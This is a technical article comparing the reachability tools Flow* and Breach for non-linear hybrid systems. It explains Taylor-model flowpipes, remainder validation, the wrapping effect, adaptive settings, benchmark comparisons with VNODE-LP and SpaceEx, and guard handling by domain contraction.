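# Reachability Analysis of Non-linear Hybrid Systems: Flow* and Breach Compared

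## Hybrid systems, reachable sets and what a tool can promise

A hybrid system changes continuously, according to differential equations, and also switches between discrete modes. Most machines in which software controls something physical are hybrid systems. Examples include a thermostat, an aircraft's collision-avoidance logic, and an insulin pump that doses by one rule when blood glucose is low and by another when it is high. Reachability analysis is the part of formal verification concerned with which states such a system can reach, and above all whether it can reach a dangerous one.

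Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans (2009), in *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models*, give the example of a simplified quadrotor helicopter that has to cross a hill. Its six continuous variables are horizontal position and speed, altitude and climb rate, and tilt angle and tilt rate. In a mode named GoToTarget, a feedback controller steers the craft towards a goal on the far side. When a proximity sensor detects that the terrain ahead or below is too close, a supervisor switches to a mode named GoUp, in which the rotors apply constant thrust until the craft is clear, and then switches back. One simulation shows whether the craft hits the hill for a single initial speed and thrust setting. Donzé and colleagues let the initial speed range from 10 to 20 and the thrust from 1.6 to 2, so any finite number of simulations leaves infinitely many combinations untested.

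Flow* computes sets that provably contain every state the system can reach. Breach estimates the reachable set from simulations, so its estimate can miss reachable states. People sometimes wrongly describe Breach as computing over-approximations, as Flow* does. Breach's developers, Donzé and colleagues, wrote that "the reachable set approximations are not guaranteed to be conservative", where "conservative" means containing every reachable state.

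### The parts of a hybrid system

A mode is a discrete state of the system with its own differential equation. A guard is the condition on the continuous state under which the system can switch to another mode. In the quadrotor's GoToTarget mode, the horizontal guard uses a critical distance to an obstacle equal to the current speed multiplied by a fixed time, so a faster craft can switch modes farther from the obstacle. A reset changes the continuous variables at the instant of a switch. The quadrotor has no resets because its position and speed carry over, but a model of a bouncing ball needs one to reverse the velocity at the floor.

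An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in a mode. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a single gas burner that heats two water tanks in turn. The burner may stay off only while both tanks are between 80 and 100 degrees, so this invariant can force a switch, whereas a guard only permits one.

In symbols, let q be the mode, x ∈ ℝⁿ the continuous variables and p the parameters. A state is a pair (q, x). While the system stays in mode q,

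dx/dt = f(q, x, p) and x ∈ Inv(q).

A switch, or jump, from q to q′ can happen when x lies in the guard set G(q, q′). It replaces x by R(x), where R is the reset for that switch, and R(x) must lie in Inv(q′). A trajectory starts in a set X₀ of initial states and alternates between continuous stretches and switches. A parameter can be treated as a variable whose derivative is zero and which no switch changes.

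The reachable set up to a time horizon T and a jump depth J is then

Reach(T, J) = {(q, x) : some trajectory from X₀ arrives at (q, x) by time T after at most J jumps}.

Let B be the bad set, the states the system must never enter. For the quadrotor, B contains every state whose altitude is at or below the terrain. The system is safe up to T and J if Reach(T, J) ∩ B = ∅. This property is called bounded-time safety. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, modelled two published insulin-dosing schemes for diabetic patients, one with nine modes and one with six, over the 360 minutes after a meal. A year later they used Flow* to prove safety properties of these models, with a jump depth of six for the nine-mode model and four for the six-mode model. Because the safety is bounded, the proofs do not cover behaviour after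 minute 360 or beyond those jump depths.

The two tools also use slightly different models. In the hybrid automata that Flow* analyses, a guard permits a jump but does not force one, so one initial state can lead to many trajectories. In the 2009 model for Breach, the system checks for a jump exactly when a guard function reaches zero, and each choice of initial state and parameters has a single trajectory. This suits simulation, which follows one trajectory at a time.

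### Why tools settle for approximations

The obvious way to compute a reachable set is a loop that starts from the initial states, adds every state the system can reach by letting time pass, then every state it can reach by a jump, and repeats until it finds no new states. If the loop stops and the set contains no state in B, the system is safe. But the loop may never stop. Doyen and colleagues point out that a system with an unbounded counter enters a new state on every round.

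No algorithm can answer the safety question for every hybrid system, even among systems far simpler than a quadrotor. Timed automata are hybrid systems whose only continuous variables are clocks, all running at rate 1. For them the safety question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock the system can pause, makes the question undecidable. The journal version, *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), shows that the question is decidable if each variable's rate of change lies in a fixed interval and the variable gets a new value, independent of the old one, whenever a jump changes that interval. Without the new values, the question is undecidable.

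Doyen and colleagues report that time-bounded reachability is still undecidable when variables' rates of change lie in arbitrary intervals, but becomes decidable if no variable can both rise and fall. A hybrid system can jump arbitrarily often in a finite time, so a tool must also cap the number of jumps to guarantee that its search ends. Undecidability applies to whole classes of systems, and the loop does sometimes stop with an answer for a particular system.

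Capping both time and jumps leaves a second obstacle, which lies in the step "let time pass". To carry it out exactly, one needs a formula for the solutions of the differential equation, and Chen and colleagues note that a known formula exists only for the simplest equations. One of their examples happens to have one:

dx/dt = 1 + x², with solution x(t) = tan(t + arctan x(0)).

If x(0) can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the reachable set at time 0.1 is the interval from 0.100 to 0.632, to three decimals. Reachable sets of non-linear models can seldom be calculated this directly. Even the glucose model is non-linear, because it multiplies insulin concentration by glucose concentration. Linear equations are much easier. According to the survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set-based tools for linear dynamics have handled hybrid systems with thousands of state variables.

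### Enclosures, estimates and single trajectories

An over-approximation, or enclosure, is a set that provably contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. For the equation above, the interval from 0.09 to 0.65 is an enclosure at time 0.1. If the bad set is x ≥ 0.7, the enclosure does not overlap it, so the system is safe at that time. If the bad set is x ≥ 0.64, the enclosure overlaps it even though no trajectory reaches it, which causes a false alarm. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) defends over-approximation in safety analysis by arguing that its only errors are false alarms.

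Over-approximation can also compound. If an enclosure touches a guard that no real trajectory touches, the tool has to follow a jump that never happens, and everything after it. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes whole branches of the search that exist only because of over-approximation. The usual remedy is a tighter enclosure, which takes more computing time.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, given a correct model. In the insulin models, Chen and colleagues assumed error-free glucose measurements. A proof about such a model does not cover a patient whose sensor reads 10% low, unless someone adds the sensor error to the model and runs the analysis again.

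An estimate is a set computed to lie close to the reachable set, without proof that it contains it. For the same equation, one can be computed by simulating a single trajectory from the midpoint x(0) = 0.25 and extrapolating linearly to its neighbours. At time 0.1 this estimate runs from 0.094 to 0.625. Both ends are within 0.01 of the true values, which is excellent for many purposes, but the true set extends to 0.632, so the estimate misses a violation if the bad set is x ≥ 0.63. Splitting the initial interval into smaller pieces and simulating from each would improve the estimate and, in this case, soon reveal the violation. Without a formula to compare against, however, one can't tell from the estimate alone when the pieces are small enough.

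A single trajectory that enters the bad set shows that the system is unsafe, but a million trajectories that stay out don't show that it is safe, because the system could still reach the bad set from an untested starting point. Even so, engineers often want a violating trajectory most, because they can replay it and see what went wrong.

Even the violating trajectory may be wrong, because it is computed by numerical integration, which introduces errors. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016) compared Breach with their own method, which encloses each trajectory in intervals and returns "valid", "unsat" (violated) or "unknown". They found two cases in which Breach reported a violation but the interval method certified that the requirement held. The first was a point spiralling very slowly outwards from a circle of radius 1, with the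 requirement that its height pass 1 on every turn. The first peak is only about 1.0016, so a small error could reverse the verdict. The second was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, where tiny errors grow until the computed trajectory is wrong.

Breach needed less than 0.01 seconds on either problem, while the interval method averaged 9.2 seconds for each Lorenz run that it certified. The interval method's enclosures also blew up after about 25 time units, and 21 of 1,000 Lorenz runs ended in "unknown". Both wrong verdicts came from systems that were chaotic or close to violating the requirement. Rounding error is not a serious worry when the violation is large, as when a quadrotor flies ten metres into a hillside.

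| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The enclosure misses the bad set | The system is safe up to T and J, if the model is correct | Later times, further jumps, errors in the model |
| The enclosure overlaps the bad set | No verdict in general | Whether the overlap is a real violation or a false alarm |
| The estimate misses the bad set | Evidence of safety, stronger when the estimated error is small | Whether a violation lies in the gap between estimate and truth |
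| The estimate overlaps the bad set | A good place to look for a violation | Whether a real trajectory goes there |
| A simulated trajectory enters the bad set | The system is unsafe, up to numerical error | How many other starting points lead there |
| No simulated trajectory enters the bad set | Those runs were safe, up to numerical error | Every starting point not simulated |

### Where the two tools come from

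Xin Chen and Erika Ábrahám at RWTH Aachen University and Sriram Sankaranarayanan at the University of Colorado developed Flow*. Their 2012 paper extended earlier work on Taylor models, which enclose a function in a polynomial plus an error interval, from purely continuous systems to systems with jumps. The prototype used interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding, so the kind of numerical error that misled Breach on the Lorenz system cannot produce a false proof. _Flow*_ (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) presented the finished tool. A user supplies a model with polynomial equations, a time horizon, a maximum jump depth and an unsafe set. Flow* encloses the states reachable within the time and jump limits and checks whether the enclosure intersects the unsafe set.

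Breach grew out of research at Verimag, a laboratory near Grenoble. In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler (2007) proposed simulating from a finite sample of initial states and drawing a tube around each trajectory, wide enough to hold all trajectories that start nearby. Alexandre Donzé described the toolbox in his doctoral thesis in June 2007. The tool paper that most later work cites followed in 2010.

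The 2007 paper is probably the source of some of the confusion about what Breach guarantees. It contains a theorem that the algorithm answers "safe" only if the system is safe. The theorem is correct but assumes tubes of exactly the right width. Donzé and Maler computed the width from sensitivities, the derivatives of a trajectory with respect to its starting point. They showed that this gives the exact width when the equations are affine (linear plus a term that does not depend on the state). For non-linear equations it leaves an error proportional to the square of the spacing between samples, and the method does not compute the constant of proportionality. A "safe" answer is therefore a proof for affine systems, numerical error aside, but an estimate for non-linear ones. *REAFFIRM* (2019), which uses Breach to repair hybrid models, states without this qualification that Breach's sensitivity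 analysis can serve "to obtain completeness results".

Breach has since moved further towards testing. Verimag's page for the tool describes it as a Matlab toolbox for simulation-based analysis and does not mention reachable sets. The uses listed there are checking recorded signals against requirements, running large batches of simulations, and falsification, the search for inputs that break a requirement. Donzé (2020), in *BreachFlows*, gives a similar account and reports industrial use, particularly by car makers and their suppliers.

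## How Flow* encloses the solutions of a non-linear differential equation

Flow* divides the time horizon into short steps and, for each step, computes a set that provably contains every trajectory during that step. Together these sets form a flowpipe. While the system stays in one mode and reaches no guard, Flow* computes the sets using Taylor models, which the physicists Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularised from the 1990s on.

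### Taylor models and their arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute with guaranteed bounds. It replaces each number with an interval that contains it, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. The results always contain the true range but are often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. This is known as the dependency problem. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, gives the example of x − x² with x between −1 and 1. The true range is −2 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 1, or −2 to 2 if the expression is written as x(1 − x).

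A Taylor model keeps most of the function in symbolic form and uses an interval only for the rest. It is a pair (p, I) over a domain D, where p is a polynomial and I is the remainder interval. It encloses a function f if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The order of the model is the highest degree allowed in the polynomial p. Raising the order usually shrinks the remainder. For eˣ with x between −1 and 1, Ábrahám (2015), in *Modeling and Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, pairs the polynomial 1 with a remainder of ±1.8, 1 + x with ±0.8, and 1 + x + x²/2 with ±0.3. At order 4, Chen gets ±0.023.

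To add two Taylor models over the same domain, one adds the parts:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

Multiplication takes more care. Write the two functions as p₁ + e₁ and p₂ + e₂, with each error e somewhere in its remainder interval, and multiply out. The product p₁p₂ may exceed the chosen order, so let r be its terms of too high a degree. Then

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − r, B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂ + B(r)),

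where B(p) is an interval containing every value that p takes on D. For example, take the model (x, [−0.1, 0.1]) with x between 0 and 1. Its square at order 2 is (x², [−0.21, 0.21]). At order 1 the term x² has to go, and since it ranges from 0 to 1, the square becomes (0, [−0.21, 1.21]). Moving terms from the polynomial into the remainder in this way is called order lowering. The result is still an enclosure, but a looser one that no longer records how the value depends on x.

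To integrate over time, Flow* integrates the polynomial and multiplies the remainder interval by [0, δ], where δ is the length of the time step. For functions such as sine, it computes a Taylor polynomial and a bound on its error. The 2015 version therefore also accepted equations with sines, exponentials, square roots and quotients.

### Building the polynomial

Let φ(x₀, t) be the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀. No formula for φ is known, but Flow* needs a Taylor model of φ that holds for all x₀ in the initial set and all t in [0, δ].

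The standard trick is to rewrite the differential equation dx/dt = f(x) as an integral equation, x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds. The right-hand side turns any function g into another function:

P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(x₀, s)) ds.

A function solves the differential equation starting from x₀ exactly when P, the Picard operator, leaves it unchanged. Picard iteration starts with a rough initial function, applies P repeatedly, and drops all terms above the chosen order.

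For the equation dx/dt = 1 + x² from the previous section, with order 4 and the constant function g₀ = x₀ as the start, the iteration gives

g₁ = x₀ + t + x₀²t

g₂ = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3

g₃ = g₂.

The polynomial has stopped changing, so p = g₂. For order k, at most k rounds are necessary.

Lie derivatives also give the polynomial p. A Lie derivative is the rate of change of a quantity along the trajectories of the equation. The first three Lie derivatives of x are 1 + x², 2x + 2x³, and 2 + 8x² + 6x⁴. Inserting these into the Taylor series in t and dropping all terms above degree 4 gives p.

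Flow* offers three variants of this computation. One runs Picard iteration in every step. Another computes the Lie series once, with symbols in place of the starting values, and reuses it. The third expands one central trajectory and the deviations from it separately. The choice matters to a user only for equations of high degree at high order. Chen timed the variants on 100 steps of a two-variable jet engine model. At order 5, all three took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds. After he added terms of degree 6 and 9 to the equations and raised the order to 11, the central-trajectory variant took 914 seconds and the other two took more than 1,500.

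### Validating the remainder

So far p is only an estimate. For x₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.1 it gives 0.6303, while the true value is 0.6320. To turn it into an enclosure, Flow* guesses a remainder interval I and applies the Picard operator to the Taylor model (p, I). This returns the same polynomial with a new remainder interval J. If J lies inside I, Flow* accepts the guess. Otherwise it enlarges the guess, shortens the step or raises the order, depending on the settings.

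Chen and colleagues use the same equation as an example, but their printed calculation changes from a step of 0.1 to 0.2 partway through. The figures below are for a step of 0.1, with x₀ between 0 and 0.5 and a guess of [−0.01, 0.01].

Let y be the unknown error, which can take any value in the guess. The operator integrates 1 + (p + y)², which expands to 1 + p² + 2py + y². The low-degree terms of 1 + p² integrate back to p. The high-degree terms of p² lie between 0 and 0.0374. Since p never exceeds 0.6304, 2py lies within ±0.0127, and y² adds at most 0.0001. These remaining terms sum to an interval from −0.0127 to 0.0502. Multiplying by [0, 0.1] and rounding outwards gives J = [−0.0013, 0.0051]. J lies inside the guess, so the guess passes.

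At time 0.1, the polynomial alone ranges from 0.1003 to 0.6304. Adding the remainder J gives an enclosure of about [0.099, 0.636], while the true reachable set is [0.1003, 0.6320]. This enclosure is tight enough to prove that the system avoids the bad set x ≥ 0.64, whereas the looser enclosure [0.09, 0.65] raised a false alarm.

Flow* can refine J by applying the operator again, this time to (p, J). Here the remainder shrinks to [−0.0002, 0.0044] and the upper end of the enclosure drops to 0.635. Further rounds tighten the enclosure only slightly, because the high-degree terms of p² contribute up to 0.0037 each time. Raising the order helps more. At order 5, the upper end of the polynomial is within 0.0001 of the true value.

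A guess can also be too small. If it is [−0.001, 0.001], the same high-degree terms push J outside it. This failure does not indicate a problem with the system, and a larger guess succeeds.

### Why acceptance proves containment

Flow* can use a guessed error bound to check that same bound without circular reasoning, as a single trajectory shows. Suppose the true solution from some x₀ left the tube p + I during the step, at time τ. Up to τ the solution was in the tube, so applying the Picard operator to it gives a value at τ that lies in p + J. The operator leaves the true solution unchanged, so the solution itself lies in p + J at τ. But p + J is strictly inside the tube, so the solution cannot be leaving it at τ.

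Chen gives a more general proof that also covers the case where J touches the edge of I. It uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map of a convex, compact set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. In this proof, the points are functions that stay within the Taylor model, and the map is the Picard operator. The unchanged function is a solution, and it is the true one because the equation has only one solution from each starting value. Chen describes the set of functions as compact, which strictly requires a limit on how steeply they can rise or fall. The integral in the Picard operator supplies such a limit, so the conclusion still holds.

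An accepted remainder also proves that the solution exists throughout the step. For example, the solution of dx/dt = 1 + x² from x(0) = 0.5 grows without bound as t approaches 1.107, so no guess can pass the test for a step of length 1.2 from t = 0.

The argument extends to disturbances that vary over time in unknown ways. If the equation contains a disturbance u(t) that stays within an interval U, Flow* replaces u(t) with the whole interval when it applies the operator. An accepted enclosure then holds for every continuous disturbance within those bounds. Chen used this on a car's cruise controller with a target speed of 20, initial speeds from 5 to 10, and a disturbance whose rate of change stayed within ±0.5. Treating the disturbance as an extra variable for part of the computation instead gives a tighter result but a larger polynomial.

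### Many steps and the wrapping effect

After each step, Flow* sets t = δ in the accepted Taylor model and uses the result as the initial set for the next step. In the example, the second step starts from

0.1003 + 1.01x₀ + 0.1x₀² + [−0.0013, 0.0051],

with the constant and the remainder rounded. The polynomial is still a function of the original x₀, so the enclosure records which starting value leads to which state.

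Keeping only the interval from 0.099 to 0.636 would do little harm here, since a one-variable set is an interval anyway. In two dimensions, keeping only a box can do severe harm. For example, if a system only rotates and its initial states form a square, then after an eighth of a turn the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If each eighth-turn step starts from the previous step's box, then after one full turn the box's sides are 16 times as long as the original square's, although the true set is back where it started. This growth, called the wrapping effect, is worse with shorter steps, and the growth factor per turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the step length goes to zero.

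*On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) lists wrapping and the dependency problem as particular sources of overestimation in interval methods. This overestimation can make the error bounds too wide to be useful or stop the integration. *Rigorous Reachability Analysis and Domain Decomposition of Taylor Models* (Berz and Makino, 2017) describes wrapping as an additional problem that arises when a computation moves sets geometrically, as the integration of differential equations does.

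In a Taylor model, the polynomial can follow a set that turns or bends, so wrapping does not affect most of the set. The remainder interval is still an axis-aligned box, which is why Chen and colleagues call it a potential source of inaccuracy. The remainder does not have to grow with every step, and in one of Chen's examples it shrinks from ±0.5 to ±0.25 in a single step because neighbouring states move closer together under the equation.

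Flow* limits the growth of the remainder box mainly by preconditioning. It writes the states at the start of a step as x = c + A·y, where c is a centre point, A is an invertible matrix, and the new variables y stay between −1 and 1. It then computes the step in terms of y. If A turns with the set, the remainder box turns too, and in the rotation example it would not grow at all. Flow* has a QR setting, which takes perpendicular axes from the standard QR matrix factorisation, and a simpler "identity" setting, which leaves the axes unturned. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews these and other types, including parallelepiped and curvilinear preconditioning, as ways to stabilise the integration.

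Shifting a variable so that its range is centred on zero can make the remainder much narrower. Chen multiplies the polynomials −x + x² and 1 + 2x − x², each with a remainder of ±0.1, for x between 2 and 4. At order 2, the remainder of the product is 413 wide. Rewriting both polynomials in terms of y = x − 3, which runs from −1 to 1, cuts the width to 22.8. Powers of a number between −1 and 1 stay small, so dropping the high-degree terms adds less to the remainder.

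Flow* must drop terms because substituting one polynomial into another raises the degree each time. A polynomial of order 4 can have 15 terms in two variables and 715 in nine. Flow* lowers the order, and it also removes any term whose values all lie within a small cutoff of zero and adds that term's range to the remainder.

Chen also found a faster way to refine remainders. The polynomial stays the same from one refinement to the next, so Flow* can store the intervals that depend only on the polynomial and recompute only the rest. On the jet engine model at order 11, this reduced the time for 100 steps from 312.6 to 47.3 seconds.

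### Settings, adaptive steps and failed runs

Users must set some of Flow*'s parameters themselves. A typical input file in Chen's thesis sets a step of 0.02, a time horizon of 10, order 8, a remainder guess of ±0.001, a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵, identity preconditioning, 53-bit numerical precision and at most 10 jumps. In 2013, Chen and colleagues called the integration of non-linear systems "often quite fragile" and saw automatic adjustment during the run as the only possible way to handle the many parameters.

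With adaptive steps, the user gives a range of step lengths and the largest remainder interval allowed in any step. Flow* tries a step and checks whether that interval passes the Picard test. If the test fails, Flow* halves the step and tries again. In the 2015 version, Flow* lengthens the next step by 10% after a success, up to the maximum length.

With adaptive orders, Flow* keeps the step size fixed and changes the order by one at a time within a range. The order can differ between variables. Flow* first raises it for the variables whose remainders exceeded the limit, and for the others only if that is not enough. A variable that only tracks time can stay at order 1 while a fast-changing one gets a higher order. In the 2013 version, users could adapt steps or orders but not both, because many combinations may be equally good and searching them takes time.

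Chen compared these schemes on the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction, and on two chaotic systems. Each cell gives the running time and the final width of the enclosure for the system's first variable.

| System and end time | Fixed step and order | Adaptive step | Adaptive order | Adaptive order per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator, 15 | 15.9 s, 0.0096 | 4.7 s, 0.0113 | 5.4 s, 0.0162 | 5.1 s, 0.0173 |
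| Lorenz, 6.5 | 767.5 s, 0.895 | 522.5 s, 1.399 | 436.6 s, 1.123 | 403.5 s, 1.125 |
| Rössler, 6 | 176.7 s, 1.401 | 143.9 s, 1.478 | 49.8 s, 1.576 | 44.5 s, 1.608 |

Every adaptive run was faster than the fixed one but gave a wider enclosure. No scheme was best throughout. On the insulin-dosing model with nine modes, Chen and colleagues reported 1,655 seconds with fixed settings, 382 with adaptive steps and 212 with adaptive orders. They concluded that adapting the orders is more advantageous. The comparison was not quite even, because the adaptive-order run also used a fixed step twice as long as the original.

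A run fails when no remainder passes the test within the permitted range. If the step would have to fall below its minimum, Flow* stops and prints a message suggesting shorter steps, a larger remainder, or a higher order. Shorter steps and higher orders slow the computation, while a larger remainder gives a looser enclosure. For some systems, no reasonable settings work. In their 2012 experiments, Chen and colleagues found no valid remainder for a five-variable model of a Watt governor, the spinning regulator of a steam engine, even with steps of 0.0001. A 12-variable model of blood-vessel growth worked only with steps of 10⁻⁸, and they followed it for just two millionths of a time unit.

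In the other kind of failure, the run finishes without a message, but the enclosure is too wide to be conclusive. In the Lorenz runs, each variable started in an interval 0.002 wide, and by time 6.5 even the tightest enclosure for the first variable was almost 450 times as wide. The system is chaotic, so part of this growth is real, but the output does not distinguish it from overestimation. A user who gets no answer can divide the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but the amount of computation multiplies with every variable.

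In _Flow* 1.2_, Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015) advise users to choose high orders and long steps rather than low orders and short steps, and to raise the order first when an enclosure is too loose. High orders may take too long with more than six variables, and they suggest a larger cutoff in that case. They say the adaptive schemes work well only if the permitted remainder is small enough. Otherwise, Flow* accepts non-trivial errors, which accumulate.

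### The comparison with VNODE-LP

Taylor models require more computation than plain intervals because the computer has to store and multiply whole polynomials. To find out what benefit this brings, Chen and colleagues compared Flow* in 2013 with VNODE-LP, an established tool by Ned Nedialkov that encloses solutions of differential equations in boxes. VNODE-LP handles only continuous systems, so the comparison involved no jumps.

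VNODE-LP often failed when the initial set was large, so the team divided each initial set into a grid of smaller boxes, searched by hand for the coarsest grid on which VNODE-LP worked, and ran it on each box separately. Flow* took each initial set whole. Each tool was limited to an hour per problem. The table gives the largest width over all variables at the end of the run.

| System | Variables | End time | Flow* time | VNODE-LP time | Flow* width | VNODE-LP width |
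|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 2 | 10 | 8.2 s | 1.9 s | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 1 | 15 s | 64 s | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Rössler | 3 | 5 | 30 s | 50 s | 2.60 | 1.95 |
| Six-variable system | 6 | 1 | 102 s | 180 s | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Six-variable system | 6 | 2 | 213 s | over 1 hour | 0.37 | none |
| Enzyme reaction | 7 | 0.001 | 469 s | failed | 15.91 | none |
| Phosphorelay, first run | 7 | 2 | 882 s | failed | 0.17 | none |
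| Phosphorelay, second run | 7 | 3 | 836 s | 3,156 s | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Genetic oscillator, first run | 9 | 0.1 | 121 s | 318 s | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Genetic oscillator, second run | 9 | 0.1 | 153 s | over 1 hour | 2.11 | none |

Flow* finished all ten problems and VNODE-LP finished six, though the paper's text mentions only three of the four failures. On the problems both finished, the enclosures were similar in width, except on the Rössler system, where VNODE-LP's was clearly tighter. The developers of Flow* chose the problems and tuned the settings, which favours their tool. However, the width comparison puts Flow* at a disadvantage, because they had to convert its Taylor models into boxes with a coarse method that widens the enclosures.

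A test in Chen's thesis shows more clearly than the totals that Flow*'s polynomials justify the extra computing time only when there is a whole set of initial states to follow. Chen ran Flow* and VNODE-LP on a two-species predator–prey model up to time 4, with initial sets of three sizes. From a single point, VNODE-LP took less than a second and gave a tighter enclosure than Flow*, which needed 3.2 seconds. From a square with sides of 0.1, the enclosure for the prey population was 0.206 wide with VNODE-LP and 0.077 with Flow*. From a square with sides of 0.2, VNODE-LP failed even at its highest order, while Flow* took 8.9 seconds and gave a width of 0.157.

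Chen then repeated the larger comparison with version 1.2.1 on nine systems, and this time VNODE-LP finished all of them. It was faster than Flow* on the three two-variable systems and slightly faster on the Lorenz system. Flow* was faster on the other five. On a nine-variable biological model, it took 298 seconds, while VNODE-LP took 39,924, or about 11 hours. The grid caused this gap, because cutting the range of each of the nine variables into four pieces makes 262,144 boxes.

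These results are more than a decade old and come from particular software versions run on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. The technique is still used in CORA, a reachability toolbox from Technische Universität München, which includes Taylor models among its set representations.

### A faster scheme for linear equations

For linear equations, guessing and testing remainders is wasted effort, because a solution formula exists. Version 1.2 of Flow* takes advantage of it. Let dx/dt = Ax + u, where A is a constant matrix and u is a disturbance that stays within a box U. The solution from x₀ is

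x(t) = e^(At)x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) u(s) ds.

The matrix exponential e^(At) is hard to approximate for large t but easy for one short step. Flow* uses the polynomial 1 + At + A²t²/2 + … + Aᵏtᵏ/k!, with 1 standing for the identity matrix, and gets the remainder from the standard error formula for Taylor series, with no Picard test. This yields an enclosure F₁ for the first step. Every later one follows from

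Fᵢ = ΦFᵢ₋₁ ⊕ B,

where Φ = e^(Aδ) moves a set forward by one step, B contains everything the disturbance can add during a step, and ⊕ adds each element of one set to each element of the other. Flow* expands this rule so that it can compute each Fᵢ directly from F₁. The error in Φ becomes as small as one likes at a high enough order. The accumulated effect of the disturbance is then the main source of overestimation, and Flow* limits it by describing that part with support functions, which record how far a set extends in any given direction.

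On a helicopter model with 29 variables, Chen got no result from the general method in two hours. The linear scheme took 198 seconds for a time horizon of 30, using order 70 and steps of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues compared the new scheme with SpaceEx, a leading tool for hybrid systems with linear equations. They chose settings for which SpaceEx's final box contained Flow*'s final enclosure. On the helicopter, the faster of two SpaceEx algorithms took 12 seconds to compute boxes and 340 to compute octagons, which also bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables. On an oscillator circuit with 34 variables, Flow* took 106 seconds. SpaceEx took 3.6 seconds to compute boxes but did not finish computing octagons within 2,000 seconds.

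SpaceEx is much faster than Flow* for checking one known bad set, because it needs bounds only in the directions that define that set. A Taylor model is not tied to particular directions, so a user can compute it once with Flow* and test it against many bad sets.

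## How Flow* follows a system from one mode to the next

A flowpipe covers the time a system spends in one mode. To continue the analysis after a jump, Flow* has to find the states in the flowpipe that satisfy the guard, apply the reset to them, and start a new flowpipe from the result.

Flow* keeps a queue of sets that it still has to analyse. Each entry records a mode, a set of states in that mode, when the system can enter it, and the number of jumps left. Flow* takes an entry from the queue and computes a flowpipe for the remaining time, one segment per time step. It removes the parts of each segment that violate the mode's invariant and checks the rest against the guard of every jump out of the mode. Where they overlap, Flow* applies the jump's reset to the overlap and adds the result to the queue, unless the sets computed so far already contain it.

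### Why guards are awkward for Taylor models

Adding, multiplying or integrating Taylor models gives another Taylor model, but intersecting one with a guard generally does not. In an example from Chen's thesis, a segment is x = 1 + x₀t, with x₀ between −1 and 1 and t between 0 and 0.4, and the guard is 1.2 ≤ x ≤ 1.4. The guard holds exactly when x₀t is at least 0.2. The pairs (x₀, t) that satisfy this form a region with a curved edge, but Flow* needs the domain of a Taylor model to be a box.

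To intersect a segment's Taylor model with a guard, Flow* combines domain contraction and range over-approximation. Chen and colleagues considered attaching the guard to the Taylor model as an extra condition, but rejected this in 2012 because it is unclear how to do arithmetic or integration with such conditional models. It would also still be necessary to check whether any state satisfies the condition. An older method draws a box around the segment and intersects the box with the guard, which is easy but brings back the wrapping effect at every jump.

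### Domain contraction

Domain contraction shrinks the ranges of the polynomial's variables without changing the polynomial itself. It discards starting values and times that cannot lead to the guard. If nothing remains, Flow* has proved that no state in the segment satisfies the guard, so the jump cannot happen during that step.

Chen and colleagues work through a segment with two state variables:

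x₁ = −5x₀ + x₀t + [−0.1, 0.1]

x₂ = x₀t − t² + [−0.1, 0.1]

Here x₀ lies between −1 and 0.01, t lies between 0 and 0.8, and the guard is x₁ ≤ x₂. Inserting the two formulas into the guard cancels the term x₀t. The two errors can differ by at most 0.2, so any state that satisfies the guard must also satisfy

t² ≤ 5x₀ + 0.2.

Since x₀ is at most 0.01, t² is at most 0.25, and t is at most 0.5. Since t² cannot be negative, x₀ must be at least −0.04. The domain therefore shrinks to x₀ ∈ [−0.04, 0.01] and t ∈ [0, 0.5], about 3% of its original area. The paper prints −0.4 instead of −0.04, which is probably a typo. The printed domain is still valid, because a contraction may keep points that are not solutions as long as it never discards a solution, but it keeps a quarter of the original area.

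Finding the smallest possible box is a non-linear optimisation problem, which is intractable in general. Ordinary gradient methods are unsuitable because they can stop at a local optimum and so cut off states that reach the guard. Flow* instead searches by halving. To raise the lower bound of x₀ in the example, it splits the range from −1 to 0.01 in the middle and uses interval arithmetic to check whether the lower half could contain a solution. The lower half cannot, since 5x₀ + 0.2 would be negative there, so the bound moves up to −0.495. Three more halvings bring it to −0.053. When the lower half might contain a solution, the search continues inside that half. Flow* treats the upper bound and the other variables in the same way, and repeats the round until the domain hardly shrinks any more.

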